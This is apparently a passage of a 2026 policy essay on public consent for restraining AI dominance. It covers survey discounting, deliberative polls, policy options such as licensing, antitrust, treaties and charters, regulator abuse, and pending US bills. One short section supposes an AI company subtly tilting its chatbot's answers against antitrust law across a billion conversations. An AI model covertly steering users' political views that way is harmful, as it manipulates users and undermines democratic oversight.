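A factor of two or three is the better starting point for AI. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more exaggeration for expensive products, and people have much less practice valuing dispersed power than groceries. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found that indirect methods produce more exaggeration than asking people for a price. Conjoint experiments are an indirect method, so their estimates may need a larger discount. But even the largest discount in the table leaves an income cut of 11%, which is a lot to pay for a political institution.

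The discount applies to the amounts people state, not to the percentage of people who hold a view, so dividing the 69% who opposed AI monopolies by 3.2 does not show that only 22% meant it. If everyone tells a pollster they would accept twice the delay they really would, the people who would accept one year in practice are those who said two years or more. The forced-choice polls did not specify a delay, so nobody can correct their results this way. The majorities for restraint may hold for a delay of a few months but disappear for one of five years.

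There is also a good argument for discounting survey answers less when the question is about a law. Someone who buys a product or donates to a cause pays whether or not anyone else does, and may hold back because one contribution achieves so little. A law makes everyone pay. Part of the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay could therefore reflect a reluctance to pay alone, which would disappear in a referendum.

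However, a single vote almost never decides a referendum, so voters can also support a principle without expecting their own choice to make them worse off. They feel the loss only after the law takes effect. The data centre results fit either explanation. Voters in Sunbury and Perry opposed data centres at least as strongly as respondents to national surveys did, although towns where opponents had organised a vote were probably more hostile than average. That opposition will face a harder test if the towns have to raise taxes or cut services, and residents can compare their town's budget with that of a neighbour that accepted a data centre.

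## From public willingness to democratic oversight

If a referendum approved a delay to AI, people who voted against it would have to wait for new medicines along with everyone else. The case for letting a majority decide is an argument from consent:

1. People should have a say in decisions that greatly affect them, especially decisions they could not reverse later.
2. One company's or country's dominance of AI would affect nearly everyone and might be permanent.
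3. So nobody should create such dominance, or knowingly allow it, without the agreement of the people who would live under it.

Haggstrom's demand that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence is a strong version of this argument.

Delay also affects everyone, and a patient who dies waiting for a cure can't reverse the decision either. Consent therefore doesn't automatically favour waiting. But voters can end a delay if they change their minds, and they could not vote away permanent dominance. John Stuart Mill argued on similar grounds that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified it. By the same reasoning, a majority should not be able to accept permanent dominance on behalf of people not yet born. This argument applies only if the dominance would be permanent. If it would last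 five years, the dying patient's objection to delay is stronger than the objection to dominance.

### Do people have settled views?

Critics doubt that the public has a settled view to consult. Support for an AI ban fell sharply when the AI Policy Institute offered guardrails as the alternative, but this doesn't show that people are undecided, since they can consistently prefer guardrails to a ban and a ban to doing nothing. There is better evidence of indecision in a RAND survey, where many people chose "None of the above" when asked who should run advanced AI.

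However, if voters are too unsure to authorise a delay, the same is true of letting one country or company dominate AI. Their uncertainty is a reason to choose policies they can revisit, and to give them more time and information before asking them to decide.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes one attempt to do this. The project, which advocates public input into AI policy, held an online dialogue with 1,041 people in 64 countries about how to share the wealth that AI creates. Participants wrote their own opinions and voted on other people's. Among other things, they considered who should run a global fund that pays out AI wealth:

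| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Who should run the fund when it starts? | 52% preferred a small expert team |
| Who should run it at global scale? | 69% preferred a large representative council |
| How should the council get its members? | 48% for expertise, 34% by election, 11% by government appointment |

Most participants wanted representation once the fund became powerful, but only a third wanted to elect the representatives. This complicates democratic oversight because the public might have no way to remove a council of experts, even a diverse and competent one. The usual alternative is government, but 56% of participants distrusted their government to do what is right and 27% trusted it.

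Participants in the dialogue also gave seemingly conflicting answers about cash and public services. When asked what they wanted for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. But when asked how a global fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash and 9% chose government grants or better services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. The change from "your community" to a global fund may also have affected the answers. If so, discussion did not remove the effects of wording.

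Participants came from an online recruitment site, 67% were under 35, and there were about 16 per country on average, so they don't represent the world's population. They also discussed money rather than control. Nearly half thought people should share AI's benefits because AI is built on shared human knowledge, but someone could receive a generous yearly payment from a dominant company and still have no way to restrain it. Participants also didn't have to accept a later cure or a lower income to prevent that dominance.

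In 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, brought together 50 members of the public as the Citizens' Biometrics Council to question experts and recommend rules for technologies such as facial recognition. People in such a group have time to change their minds, but a vote among 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Facial recognition is also a much narrower subject than dominance of AI. Researchers could recruit a large random sample, let half of it deliberate about dominance and delay, and compare the two halves' answers.

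### Can one country decide for the others?

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, but if they voted to delay AI, everyone else would wait too, including people who expect to gain a great deal from it. In the Collective Intelligence Project's dialogue, 80% of participants from sub-Saharan Africa thought AI's benefits were likely to reach their region, the most optimistic answer of any region. If Jones is right that extra income is worth most to poorer people, they would also lose the most from slower growth.

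This objection applies even more strongly to dominance by an American company, which people abroad could not vote to end. A country doesn't need foreigners' permission to stop its own companies from acquiring such power, just as it doesn't need permission to stop them from bribing foreign officials. But it isn't entitled to ignore the harm that delay causes abroad, which it could reduce by sharing existing medicines and AI systems.

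A worldwide vote is impossible because many governments don't hold free elections, and governments rather than people vote in the United Nations. The closest substitute is probably an agreement among many countries, together with good surveys where people can't vote freely.

### Could AI companies steer the vote?

A leading AI company could influence the vote on whether to restrain it. In the panel that Digiday describes, three companies' chatbots receive about nine in ten prompts. Participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's dialogue trusted chatbots more than they trusted their elected representatives, and 38% agreed that AI would make better decisions than elected governments, while 28% disagreed. Without lying to its users, a company could make its chatbot's answers slightly less favorable to antitrust law across a billion conversations, and outsiders might never notice.

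People's opinions about AI are hard to change in some settings. Clearer Thinking found that longer descriptions of AI's dangers hardly raised concern. But reading a paragraph in a survey is very different from months of conversation with a trusted chatbot.

The risk of manipulation is a good reason to ask people early, while several companies compete and users can compare their chatbots' answers. Consent given after one company dominates would be worth little. Leaving the decision to officials wouldn't solve the problem, because companies lobby officials too and have far fewer of them to persuade.

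### What public support can and can't do

Public support makes it easier for politicians to pass a law and harder for their successors to repeal it. It also makes the law more legitimate, which gives people who are worse off under it more reason to comply. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, whose organisation wants mandatory audits of AI developers, reports being more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier, partly because the public has become more engaged.

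But AP also found no consensus in Congress on what a law should contain, and President Trump opposes anything that might hold the industry back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member votes, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Support among Republican voters may therefore matter more than a larger national majority.

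A group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement won most of the 1982 state referendums on a freeze, but neither superpower adopted one. Public support can make a policy attractive to voters' own government without persuading a rival government to accept it.

Public support also can't show that a policy works. In the break-even calculation, voters are the best judges of how bad dominance would be and how much they would mind waiting, but they have no special knowledge of how much a treaty or an antitrust case would change the chance of dominance. A ban with 90% support would not make anyone safer if it drove AI research into secret military projects.

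### Who would hold power under each policy

Every way of preventing dominance gives power to somebody:

| Policy | Who would hold power | What might come later | What check would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A national regulator | New models and the products that need them | Courts, the legislature and states |
| Competition law | Enforcement agencies and judges | Models that need one firm's combined money and chips | Appeals and competing firms |
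| Shared access | The owner, unless it gives up weights or chips | Later models, if sharing discourages investment | Other users, if the owner can't cut them off |
| Joint international project | Its board and the country that hosts it | Most progress while members negotiate | Members' votes, inspections and copies of the AI |
| Treaty limiting frontier AI | Member governments and inspectors | Benefits that need larger models | Expiry and the right to withdraw |

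Licensing lets a regulator refuse a dangerous model, but if the licence depends only on safety tests, a careful monopolist will pass them. Licensing may even help the leader, because a large company can afford approval more easily than a small one. To prevent dominance, a licence would need conditions on what else its holder may own or control.

**Competition law** targets private power directly, and companies can challenge each decision in court. Its main weakness is that it is slow. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company did not break up until 1984. Even a one-year case would outlast the nine-month lag that Chinese models may soon have. American antitrust law also does not restrain the American government.

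**Shared access** can mean sharing the resources for building AI, such as chips and data, sharing access to finished systems, or sharing the profits (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*). Payments to the public and cheap access could reach people quickly, including in poor countries, but the owner would still control the AI. Giving others the resources to build it would disperse control much more, but could also spread dangerous capabilities and intensify competition. Leading countries would be most reluctant to share these resources.

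Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful countries could use sharing to coerce weaker ones. A country whose hospitals depend on an American model would find it hard to defy a government that could switch the model off. Access to AI prevents this only if recipients can keep running it without the owner's permission.

**A joint international project** would need more than an even division of votes, because if all its computers were in one country, that country could seize them. Each member would need to be able to inspect the work and keep a usable copy, although more copies would mean more chances for theft. For now, the United States is unlikely to join. At a summit in India in February, its delegation argued against global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

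**A treaty limiting frontier AI** could cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers such a cap for the NATO countries and China, and how it should end. Progress would slow but not stop, since developers could still improve their data and algorithms. The cap should help followers, because a leader with many more chips could no longer use them all on one enormous model, but the leader would keep any advantage in algorithms.

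Finke recommends a fixed initial period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would then specify the conditions for raising the cap. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. This would let them respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. Finke examined comparable treaties on subjects from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, and none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose.

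Finke's conditions concern safety. An expert council might raise the cap after correctly finding that researchers had made AI safe, leaving the leading country free to dominate. A treaty against dominance would also need conditions on control, such as requiring that other members be able to inspect the leader's AI and match what it can do. Finke warns that AI companies would try to satisfy the conditions without reducing the danger, and that others might try to keep the cap after it was no longer needed.

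### When the regulator becomes the danger

A body strong enough to stop a dominant company must be able to inspect the company, give it orders and enforce them. It could use the same powers to make the company serve the body's own ends. The result could be worse than private dominance, because governments also have police and armies.

A regulator therefore has to reduce the total chance of dominance, including dominance by the government. Suppose regulation cuts the chance that a company dominates AI from 20% to 10%. As before, dominance is as bad as losing 8 good years, and the delay takes away 0.2. The average person gains 0.8 years from the lower risk, or 0.6 after subtracting the delay. Regulation is still worthwhile if it creates less than a 7.5% chance that the government dominates instead. If government dominance would be twice as bad as company dominance, the limit falls to 3.75%.

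*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public in June. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate". The government may have had sound security reasons, but an administration that can take a company's best products off the market on a disputed legal basis can also press that company for favours.

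The same government is a major user of AI. In May the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight leading companies' systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A June executive order asked developers to submit advanced models for government review, including classified tests, up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews. A government that kept a model from the public for safety reasons but continued to use it would gain the kind of lead that regulation should prevent.

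A world body would be harder to resist, because there would be no other government to oppose it or shelter its critics. It would be much less dangerous if it could only inspect and forbid than if it also ran the world's best AI model. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites but has no bombs. But even an agency without its own AI would in effect choose who dominates if it could exempt one project from a global cap.

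Finke mentions proposals under which countries would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. This would avoid giving a single body sole power to stop AI, but it would also let one hostile member demand concessions by threatening to halt everyone else's AI.

Other safeguards address specific abuses:

| Possible abuse | Safeguard |
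|---|---|
| Shutting down a critic's AI | Emergency orders lapse after a few weeks unless a court renews them |
| Keeping the best AI for government use | The government can't use a model that it withholds from everyone else, except with approval from the legislature |
| Favouring one company | The regulator publishes its tests and the reasons for each decision |
| Joining forces with the company | Different bodies inspect AI, license it and buy it |

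The June controls show that the executive branch can already act forcefully without a new law. A statute that requires evidence, allows appeals and sets time limits could therefore leave the government with less arbitrary power than it has now, although some people conclude that it is safest not to create a strong regulator at all. The statute's limits would work only while officials and soldiers obeyed the courts, so a government that could replace those officials and soldiers with AI loyal to it would remain dangerous under any statute.

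### US policy in December 2026

The United States has a voluntary agreement and several proposed laws. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers: internal safety controls, a company team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

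All four layers concern safety, and nobody can enforce them in court. The signatories will also meet regularly to set industry standards, which could help them make AI safer but might let the largest companies write rules that suit themselves. Trump shows no sign of wanting to prevent American dominance. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes him predicting at the signing that there is "probably not going to" be a second place.

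Three bills would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status | Main difference | Effect on concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised by its Democratic sponsor | No binding federal safety standards | Small, through outside scrutiny of leading companies |
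| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Developers need approval before release | Uncertain, since approval may favour large companies |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators work inside companies | Indirect, through limits on how fast AI improves |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework, not yet a bill | Companies can't own both AI systems and infrastructure | Direct, through separation and break-ups |

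The main provisions of FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE that Hashim and colleagues describe all concern safety, but one part of SAFE could also matter for dominance. It would let the government limit how quickly a company's AI improves and require meaningful human oversight of its development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research, which is the most likely way for a developer's lead to help it get further ahead. SAFE would also require tests before a company uses a model internally, so a developer could not avoid scrutiny by keeping its best AI unreleased.

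Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Homeland Security Department shut down powerful AI, but only systems that companies offer to others. The bill might not cover a company that used its strongest model only for its own research.

SAFE would give the government a lot of power over developers. Its sponsors promise due process and describe the emergency powers as targeted, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Those powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months, so they would not start until July 2028 even if Trump signed the bill in January 2027.

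Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban that worked everywhere would stop anyone from dominating through superintelligence. But the definition in a summary of the plan includes AI able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). Read broadly, this might cover systems already useful in medicine, and the public would lose those benefits permanently.

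Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act deals with concentrated power most directly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would have to approve every AI company worth $1 billion or more, with reapproval every ten years. Companies could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both, and those that used their dominance to suppress competitors could be ordered to break up. Unions and the public would have representatives on company boards.

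This would replace some private power with political power. A company that needs Congress's approval to exist has good reason to please whichever party controls Congress, and federal inspectors could order it to shut down its systems. Jayapal would have state attorneys general advise the new authority and help enforce the rules, which provides some protection against abuse by the federal government.

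The charter could also delay medical benefits, because it would bar AI companies from owning pharmaceutical businesses. Google's parent company, Alphabet, might have to sell Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. The delay could be short if the two companies kept working together under contract, or longer if the separation left Isomorphic with less money and computing power. A pollster could ask Americans whether they would still support the separation if it meant waiting two more years for AI-designed drugs.
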